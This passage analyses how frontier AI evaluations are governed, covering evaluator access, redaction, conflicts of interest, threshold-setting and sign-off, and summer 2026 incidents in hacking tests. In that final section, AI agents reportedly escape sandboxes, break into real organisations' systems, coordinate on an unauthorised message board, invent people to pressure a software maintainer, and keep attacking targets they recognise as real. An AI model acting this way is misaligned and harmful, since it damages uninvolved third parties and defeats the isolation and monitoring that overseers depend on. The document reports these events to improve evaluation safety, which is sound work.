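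### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Critics of OpenAI's programme say it falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages matter for reviewing tests because employees may discuss a doubtful result there long before anyone documents it formally.

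Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak may have a grievance over his firing, but he also had relevant experience as OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the evaluators have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

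Both sides are partly right. OpenAI is giving outsiders material that a pre-release evaluator such as SecureBio did not receive for GPT-6 Astra, and Apollo has called its own pilot an ambitious first step. But the lack of standards does not excuse the gap between Altman's promise and the terms of the agreements. Altman chose the phrase "employee-like", and the Forum had explained in its letter what that could mean two months before OpenAI announced the agreements. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

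Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to the pledge, since METR sees roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, but OpenAI has done more to meet the Forum's condition about variety. Four organisations with different specialities may notice problems that one team would overlook, even if that team could read everything.

### What redaction does to a finding

Evaluators who see confidential material cannot publish all of it. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. For example, a new training method that makes models improve faster is valuable to competitors and also important to anyone trying to judge how soon dangerous capabilities will appear.

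The agreements differ in what the company can keep out of a report and in what the evaluator can say about the gaps:

| Evaluator | What the company can keep from the public | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | Everything except a broad summary, and sensitive details in the summary | They could not independently disclose redactions |
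| METR at Anthropic | Narrowly defined details | It can dispute a redaction publicly without revealing the content |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models | It can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

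A METR report published on 5 November 2026 shows how much redaction can matter. METR studied the pace of AI development at Anthropic, using staff interviews and internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that this work began before the embedding programme and is separate from it. But METR faced the same conflict between access and publication.

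The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, one year's progress would have taken about 23 months. METR concluded that most of the acceleration was due to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

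A reader can understand the 1.9 figure and see how uncertain it is, but can't as easily check why development sped up. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. The company withheld exactly what was driving the acceleration. A sceptic might suspect that better training data or newly hired researchers explain more of it than METR believes, but neither the sceptic nor METR's defenders can settle this without the redacted evidence.

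Some of the evidence also relies on employees' own estimates. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. People can easily misjudge their own productivity, and a twelvefold gain would be hard to reconcile with progress that had only about doubled unless something else was holding the research back. But METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Readers would need the details of METR's analysis to judge how it weighed these estimates.

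METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR could say this because it had read a private version of the report and other internal data. Readers have only the public version, so they have to trust METR's description of the difference. Without someone who had seen both versions, they would not have known about the problem.

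McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the information is commercially sensitive and that it could show other companies how to develop AI faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. The second reason is a legitimate safety concern, but it favours the company as much as the first, and outsiders cannot tell which one justified a particular redaction. An independent person with access to the full text could rule on each redaction, as the Safety and Security Committee might if Transluce brought a dispute to it.

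Redactions do not always matter so much. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated at the start that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. With this kind of statement, readers can tell whether redactions removed part of the reasoning or only details. They still have to rely on METR's judgement of what is important, so it matters whether METR is independent.

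### Money, jobs and other ties

Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest, since Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluation. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic has acknowledged the problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) emphasizes that the company would prefer pooled or government funding to the arrangement it announced. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the things evaluators need and said that they should not hold equity in a company they evaluate.

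Accenture's ordinary business may be a bigger problem than the fee. It sells projects that help companies and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when clients trust AI. If those projects use Claude, Anthropic's model, a critical report could cost Accenture sales. The Forum's letter would exclude evaluators that have other significant business with frontier AI companies. Anthropic presents Accenture's experience as a qualification, and it does give Accenture knowledge of how customers use models. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, while a small evaluator might not be.

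METR avoids this conflict by relying on donations. It accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it does not need a developer's money to continue. However, developers give METR free model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company that withdrew them would therefore harm more of METR's work than a single assessment, and it could do so without breaking any promise not to interfere with METR's findings.

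Personal ties are harder to remove than financial ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The critics have not shown that these ties changed a finding, and METR's conclusion that Anthropic's risk report understated the acceleration did not favour the company. A reader who trusts METR's report could still want a rule against job talks during an assessment, such as those one METR evaluator held with Anthropic.

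Such ties are common partly because so few people can do this work. METR now evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside, and Accenture intends to work with other developers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before making it an evaluator, but Goodfire rejected the idea. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. The small pool of evaluators also adds to the companies' fear of leaks to rivals.

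Long cooling-off periods would reduce both the leaks and the conflicts over jobs, but they could also discourage people from becoming evaluators. An engineer might refuse the role if it meant giving up jobs at every major AI company for two years afterwards. A shorter ban, limited to the company the person had just evaluated, would deal with the most serious cases and deter fewer people. Evaluators could also adopt a rule that anyone discussing a job with a developer immediately stops work on that developer's assessment.

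With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund that pays evaluators regardless of what they find, so no company could threaten an evaluator's income by cancelling a contract. Anthropic supports pooled or government funding in the long term. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that, until such funding exists, the company plans to use different arrangements for different evaluators, including paying Accenture directly and having METR use its own money.

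Changing who pays evaluators would not be enough if developers still chose them, because a company could pass over an organisation that had criticised it and pick a more lenient one. The fund paying the evaluators would also have to assign them, or at least let them stay in place for several years. Even then, the developer would control access to its systems unless someone else could order it to open them.

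## Should those who design a test also decide whether the model passes?

An embedded evaluator with complete access to a developer's systems could still only advise. The developer would set the threshold, write the protocol, run the test and make the acceptance decision. A different person or organisation could do each of these four jobs. Whoever does one of them can affect whether the model passes, which here means that the result puts it below the threshold:

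- Setting the threshold: a narrow definition of the dangerous capability covers fewer models.
- Writing the protocol: a small token budget, or a scoring rule that throws out doubtful successes, lowers the model's score.
- Running the test: a team that puts little effort into elicitation also gets a lower score.
- Making the acceptance decision: executives can give more weight to reassuring evidence, or accept more risk.

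In the invented network test, one developer did all four, and even an honest team in that position can end up correcting only the mistakes that stand in the way of a release. The people who wanted to release the model checked its three successes and disallowed one, but nobody looked as closely at the seven networks it had failed to solve. If one of those simulations had crashed halfway through, the model might have deserved another success, and the error would have stayed in the result.

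### The arithmetic of choosing a rule afterwards

Suppose a model really is above the threshold, and there are five defensible ways to score its test. Each rule has a 20% chance of wrongly giving the model a pass, and these chances are independent. If the team chooses its rule after seeing the results, the chance that at least one of the five gives a pass is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The team therefore has a 67% chance of finding a respectable justification for releasing a model that should have failed. With two rules to choose from, the chance would be 36%, and with ten it would be 89%. These chances apply if the team would have accepted any of the arguments after noticing support for it in the logs, even if nobody calculates every score and picks the best.

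Real scoring rules are not independent, because evaluators apply them to the same logs. If the five rules formed two groups, and the rules within each group always agreed, the chance of a pass would fall to 36%. If all five always agreed, it would be 20%. In real cases, the chance is probably between 20% and 67%. It can be well above 20%, since METR's scoring rules for GPT-5.6 Sol gave time horizons from 11 hours to over 270 hours for the same attempts.

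Fixing one rule before the test, as many medical trials and psychology studies now do, brings the chance back to 20%. But this assumes that whoever fixes the rule doesn't know which one is lenient, and a developer that has tested several earlier models may have a good idea. Suppose the five rules have chances of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35% of wrongly passing the model, which still average 20%. A team that chooses after the test has a 69% chance of finding a rule that passes the model, while a team that commits in advance to the most lenient rule has a 35% chance. An outsider who persuaded the team to use the strictest rule would reduce the chance to 5%.

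Committing to a rule in advance therefore solves only part of the problem. The rest depends on who chooses the rule, which is the main argument for having someone other than the developer approve the protocol.

The same arithmetic applies to outside evaluators. An evaluator that wins attention or donations with alarming findings might prefer rules that fail a model. If it could choose among five rules after seeing the results, and each had an independent 20% chance of failing a safe model, it would have a 67% chance of finding at least one that failed the model. Joint sign-off would bind both sides to a rule before either knew which rule favoured it.

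### Who holds each role at the companies

Frontier developers publish their thresholds and decision procedures in safety frameworks. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company holds all four roles.

Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members. The company's experts assess the risks and draft a risk report, using their own tests and, where the company thinks it appropriate, tests by outsiders. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards.

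Anthropic's responsible scaling officer can propose a new threshold, interpret the existing one and approve a release. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions in METR's report, and adds that Anthropic was planning to go public in November. Anthropic bars outside reviewers, who can only comment, from having a financial interest in the company. It has no such rule for the two executives who make the decision. Such a rule would be impractical because founders and chief executives usually own shares.

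In one important exception to the executives' control, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger already posed by competitors' models. A veto makes sense here, because almost any release looks harmless if rivals are about to release something similar. But the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and its veto applies to the finished report, while the protocol needs no approval from outside the executive team.

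Outside reviewers have no veto. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions that would prevent readers from judging its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the first condition as a very high bar. Anthropic also decides whether a report meets these conditions. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review on its own initiative, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for management to pick friendly ones.

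The timing also limits what reviewers can achieve. They receive the report within a week of when the board does and have 30 days to comment, by which time the executives may have approved it. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust begin theirs.

The other two leading developers assigned the roles in much the same way in 2025. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designated decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, an internal governance body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. Both companies chose their own thresholds, and neither gave an outside evaluator the power to block a release.

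### How Anthropic defined, revised and applied one threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows what can happen when one company holds several of these roles. It covers AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. For a speed-up to count as dramatic, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling and that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

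Anthropic changed this definition twice in 2026, after rewriting the whole policy in February. In April it specified that progress itself has to double, since researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the rate of progress. In July it ruled out cases where progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has been hard to define. This is reasonable, but the July change also closed off one way Anthropic's models might have met the threshold.

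Anthropic based its August risk report on its models as of 15 July, a week after that change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this disagreement on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July.

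Anthropic announced a different conclusion five days later. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company states that it has met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress, "based on what we expect from future models". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic states that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

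The words "or expect" make a large difference here. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with an interval that ranged from below two to above it. METR's baseline differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy, but the figures show how the choice of rule could matter. An assessor who required the whole interval to be above two would conclude that the company had not reached the threshold, while one who relied on expected progress could conclude that it had.

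It is also unclear what the announcement commits Anthropic to. Under the policy, a model is "highly capable", and so can trigger a compulsory outside review, if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses this threshold. The company has now concluded that its overall progress meets the threshold but that its newest released model does not. Anthropic could therefore argue from the policy's wording that the review is not yet compulsory, and its responsible scaling officer decides how to interpret the policy.

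None of this shows that Anthropic interpreted its rules dishonestly. Shortly before a planned stock market listing, it announced that it had met a safety threshold, which is some evidence that it does not always interpret its rules in its own favour. But outsiders cannot easily tell a justified clarification from a convenient one when the same people write, interpret and apply the rule. If the July change had required an independent party's approval, that party could have asked, before Anthropic replaced the old definition, whether current models would meet it.

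### Executive Order 14409

The US government has taken on some of the same roles for models that might be dangerous if hackers used them. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, an intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which protects civilian networks) to jointly develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had until 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

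The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It argues that without an outside check, nobody with the necessary expertise can catch mistakes.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* takes the order to mean that three agencies build the benchmark and the NSA's director makes the final decision on each model. The text of the order only partly supports this reading. After giving the three agencies their joint task, the order states, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with other officials. "Determination" could refer to the threshold, in which case the director chooses it and the order does not specify who rules on individual models. It could instead refer to the designation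 of a particular model, in which case the three agencies choose the threshold together and the director applies it.

Under either interpretation, the NSA helps to write the test and its director makes the most important decision about it. The Federation is right about the overlap, but the order does not clearly give the director sole control of both the standard and the verdict. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasises instead that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision. The three agencies only have to consult NIST.

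A designation has fairly mild consequences. A developer that joins the voluntary scheme gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out a compulsory licence or any requirement for government clearance before release, so the developer still makes the acceptance decision. A mistaken designation might delay a participating company by a few weeks, and if a designation were missed, the government would not get early access.

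The NSA, unlike a developer, earns nothing when a company releases a model, so its overlapping roles don't create the same conflict of interest. But it could have a different one, because an intelligence agency may want early access, for its own purposes, to a model that is good at hacking, and a low threshold would bring more models into the scheme.

Secrecy makes any such bias hard to detect. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may not learn its result, since the agencies share assessments only "as appropriate". It quotes Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, who objects to a label based on a benchmark that companies "can't see or contest". His complaint applies best to models already on the market, which the NSA can test without permission. To test an unreleased model, the government would normally need the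 developer to provide access, which the order makes voluntary.

IAPS, a think tank, welcomed the classified benchmarks as a step towards a more systematic approach to security risks. Keeping the test items secret is reasonable, but the agencies could still publish how many runs they do, how they treat refusals and who hears an appeal. Those details would not help an attacker much.

### The proposal for separate assessors

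The Federation of American Scientists proposes dividing the roles by adding an assessor between the developers and the agencies. The defence department would appoint federally funded research and development centres, outside organisations that do long-term research for the government, as assessors. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and one of the centres run by the nonprofit MITRE. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

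| Role | Anthropic's policy | Executive Order 14409 | The Federation's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose it, and the board approves it | The NSA's director or the three agencies, depending on the interpretation | Government agencies |
| Writing the protocol | Anthropic's experts | The three agencies | The agencies, with research centres assessing the standard |
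| Running the test | Anthropic's staff and invited outsiders | Not specified | Research centres assess the models |
| Deciding whether a model meets the threshold | Anthropic | The NSA's director, on most readings | Government agencies |
| Making the acceptance decision | The chief executive and responsible scaling officer, sometimes with the board and the Trust | The developer | The developer |

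These centres have cleared staff and secure facilities. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money, which would make them fairly independent of developers.

The centres would be less independent of the government. They already work with the agencies whose benchmark they would assess, and some depend on the defence department for contracts. A centre that found a serious fault in the NSA's threshold would have to tell an important client. The proposal would still improve on a single agency checking its own work, particularly if the centres could report disagreements to Congress or an inspector general. But because it divides the work between organisations with the same funder, it protects better against technical errors than against pressure from senior officials.

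### The objections to separation

People who design a test often know the threat best. Someone who has spent months studying how a model could help an attacker will probably write a better protocol than a committee that spends an afternoon on it. The NSA is a strong example, because it knows things about real cyberattacks that most outsiders can't. Designers can still use this knowledge to write the protocol if someone else has to approve it. The approver needs enough expertise to ask good questions and the right to written answers. This works less well for highly specialised or classified threats, where the only competent approvers may be the designers' close colleagues.

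Separating the two roles also takes time. Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report, whereas SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra. If each protocol needed a 30-day review just before release, approving the test could take longer than running it. Rushing also has drawbacks. Anthropic used to require comprehensive assessments every three months, but extended the interval to six in 2024 because the shorter one had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over better methods.

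A developer and an approver could avoid most of the delay by agreeing on a protocol for a family of models months before the next one is ready. The approver would then review only what had changed for each new model. Anthropic already separates some of its risk analysis from individual releases by publishing full risk reports every three to six months. A new model with an unexpected ability could still need a fresh review and a delay, but a delay is easiest to justify in that case.

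The objection best supported by practical experience is that a frozen protocol can miss a new failure. Anthropic once planned for its board to approve evaluations in advance, the closest any of these policies has come to sign-off, but it dropped the idea in October 2024. According to the policy's changelog, fixed tests could miss emerging risks or be too conservative, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

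In a self-review from the same month, Anthropic found that its team had replaced the autonomy tasks specified in the policy without updating the policy first. The company believed that the new tasks better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It may well have been right, but it also acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Readers therefore had some reason to want a second opinion on whether the new tasks were better.

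The team could have handled this case fairly easily by recording the amendment, the reason for it and whether anyone had already seen results. It could also have run the old tasks alongside the new ones. If a model had passed both versions, the change would not have affected the verdict.

If the two versions disagreed, someone would have to choose between them. A strict rule would require a pass on both. If the results were independent, a dangerous model with a 20% chance of passing each version would pass both only 4% of the time. But the rule would also hold back more safe models. A safe model with a 90% chance of passing each version would pass both 81% of the time, and if the amendments had produced five versions, it would pass all five only 59% of the time.

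A better rule would let amendments that make the test harder to pass take effect immediately, but require the approver's consent for those that make it easier after the results are in. In the invented network test, the developer would have had to ask the approver before excluding the success with the password. The approver might well have agreed, but it would have had no stake in the release. Somebody also has to record changes that make the test harder, because an approver that only ever accepts such changes could eventually produce a test that no useful model can pass.

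Amendments can't help with a danger that nobody thought to test for. So evaluators also need time to explore the model freely, as SecureBio's biologists did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a way to report surprises directly to whoever decides whether the model passes. If the protocol were the only evidence that counted, signing it off could make the developer less alert.

Finally, an outside approver may share the blame for a bad release it didn't know enough to prevent. A developer could point to the approver's signature after an accident, even if the approver had seen only a summary. Learning enough takes time. METR drew on weeks of inside access when it disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, and an approver with a few days and a written plan could not have done the same analysis.

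A precise sign-off would reduce this problem. It would name the version of the protocol, list what the approver had and had not seen, and state that it did not endorse releasing the model. The approver would also need the right to refuse and to publish the refusal. But many people would still read "independently approved" as "safe". Evaluators who already worry about their reputation might sensibly decline to sign anything without much deeper access than most get today.

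Another remedy is to give the outsider authority that matches their responsibility. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties ultimately determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if they found the risk unacceptable.

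This would take the final say on acceptance away from the company, which none of the frameworks does. A regulator with that power could demand the information it needed, and could not claim afterwards that it had only given advice. It would also need limits, because a regulator that wrote the tests, set the thresholds and decided who passed would have the overlapping roles that the Federation of American Scientists criticises at the NSA, with the added power to stop a release.

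## Who checks that an evaluation is safe to run?

An approver who asks only whether a test measures the right thing can miss the danger it poses to outsiders. This danger became obvious in the summer of 2026, when several evaluations led to attacks on uninvolved people and companies.

An agentic test can harm outside computers while it runs, because the model issues commands to real machines, sometimes for days. A multiple-choice biology test doesn't carry this risk, because the model only writes answers. In a hacking test, the model tries to break into a system, and evaluators often switch off the safeguards that would stop a customer from using it to do the same. The only remaining protection is the sandbox, the isolated set of computers on which the model's commands run, which keeps an attack on a simulated company from reaching a real one.

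### The incidents of summer 2026

The most serious case happened at OpenAI, which was testing several models on ExploitGym, a very difficult set of hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and searched other companies' systems for solutions. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible.

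OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its past evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, the earliest in April, in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All six involved a test environment from Irregular, a contractor that runs security evaluations. The models were told in their prompt that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and they mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. One model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

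Models from two other developers did similar things in Irregular's tests. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. Meta announced its own case the next day. Mann identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and cites an unnamed source who said it had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026).

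AISI had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented harm.

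Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine affected runs were Mythos 5's, about a fifth of its 43. That fraction is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

### Isolation and permitted targets

Trial runs are a bad way to find out whether a sandbox is sealed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a pilot of 1,000 runs would have had less than a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of producing one. An engineer could have found the fault in a minute by trying to open an outside website from the test machine. Anthropic lists this kind of check among the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

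OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about. Besides checking the sandbox, a reviewer therefore has to ask what an agent could reach if the isolation failed, including any passwords and internal systems.

The protocol should also list the systems the model may attack. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one, but in this case its initial review missed a little-known domain. Someone could also register a matching domain after the review. Irregular now wants to recheck its evaluations before every run, so an approval given months earlier would no longer be enough.

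Telling the model about the limits helps, but evaluators can't rely on it, so the network should block everything that is not on the permitted list. Anthropic's prompt set no limit on where the model could look for the hidden information. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt named the permitted networks and several forbidden systems but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. Telling a model that it is offline when it isn't may be worse than giving no instruction, because it gives the model a reason to assume that real companies are simulated. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and it carried on each time. Only the newest of the three models stopped because it recognised this, and Anthropic warns against concluding much from so few cases.

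Stricter isolation can make a test less realistic. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests, although the company maintains that some evaluations need controlled access because real attackers use the internet. AISI is building finer controls that would let agents download tools without contacting strangers. These controls would preserve more of the test's validity but give the reviewer more settings to check.

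### Tasks that may have no solution

The 2026 incidents suggest that broken or unsolvable tasks can make a test dangerous as well as inaccurate. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the breach. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding the permitted scope.

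AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards forbidden methods. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had correct instructions. Still, a reviewer who confirms that each task has a permitted solution improves the score and the safety of the test.

Evaluators need to keep some unsolved tasks, because the hardest ones show when a new model outperforms earlier ones. But they can give the model an acceptable way to give up and limit how long it keeps trying. OpenAI found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning caused most of the incident. Raising the limit on reasoning can make a test more dangerous, because an agent that is stuck has more time to look for a way around the rules. Anyone who approves a higher limit should also ask for closer monitoring.

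### Monitoring and the decision to stop

AISI ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and AISI had no system designed to watch the evaluation while it ran. Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest incident.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. One of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, the security team repaired the affected service and the evaluations resumed. The people in charge of that response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

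OpenAI already monitored many models' written reasoning during training, but not during these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may somewhat overstate how well the system would have done, since OpenAI had by then studied the behaviour the system needed to catch. Even so, OpenAI could have run some monitoring without making the tasks easier or harder, so concern about validity was no reason to leave it out.

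Monitoring a hacking test is harder than monitoring an office network because, as Irregular points out, ordinary security tools flag most of what the model is supposed to do. The list of permitted targets helps, because a monitor can ignore attacks on the simulated network and raise an alarm when the model contacts anything else.

A new OpenAI rule makes the most severe alerts harder for staff to explain away. Staff who receive one are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the June alert had fallen into that category, on-call staff would have needed evidence to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI is also making clearer who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Control over restarts matters as much as the power to stop a run, because the Hugging Face breach came after a restart.

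### Who had approved the tests

In their public accounts of these incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and AISI do not name a person or committee that approved the setup. They describe some of the decisions behind it and what they changed afterwards:

| Test | What is known about approval | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | OpenAI had validated the sandbox; on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June | Stronger isolation; compulsory monitoring of written reasoning when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning |
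| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | The two companies had different understandings of internet access | Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July; it plans more monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI and Meta models | Irregular's engineers chose the target's name, and its initial review missed the real domain | No internet access; plans to agree each setup with customers in writing |
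| AISI's 122 runs | AISI allowed internet access as standard in its cyber tests | Staff must justify internet access each time; live monitoring; checks that tasks are solvable |

AISI's explanation is the most useful for designing a sign-off. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its guidelines already recommended fitting the sandbox to the evaluation. An approval should therefore expire when a more capable model arrives, even if the test has not changed.

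Less is public about Meta. A letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questions how the company authorises reduced safeguards during evaluations.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run while it collected more evidence that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked. It added a compulsory alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra before wider use inside the company. These steps make further work depend on evidence, but OpenAI has not said that anyone outside the company approves that evidence.

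OpenAI's plans for outside testers come closer to joint sign-off. On 4 August it promised to review how it agrees on scope with these testers, assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets conditions for monitoring and stopping. A developer should have a say in these decisions, since its model could do the damage. But it could also use safety as an excuse to block a test that might embarrass it. The developer should have to give written reasons for a refusal, and someone with no stake in the release should settle any dispute.

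### Independence is not competence

AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and Irregular is a separate company from the developers whose models it tests. Both still lost control of tests they ran. Independence makes an evaluator less likely to choose a lenient pass mark, but no better at configuring a network. OpenAI's failure in its own environment is equally good evidence that developers are not reliably better at this than independent evaluators.

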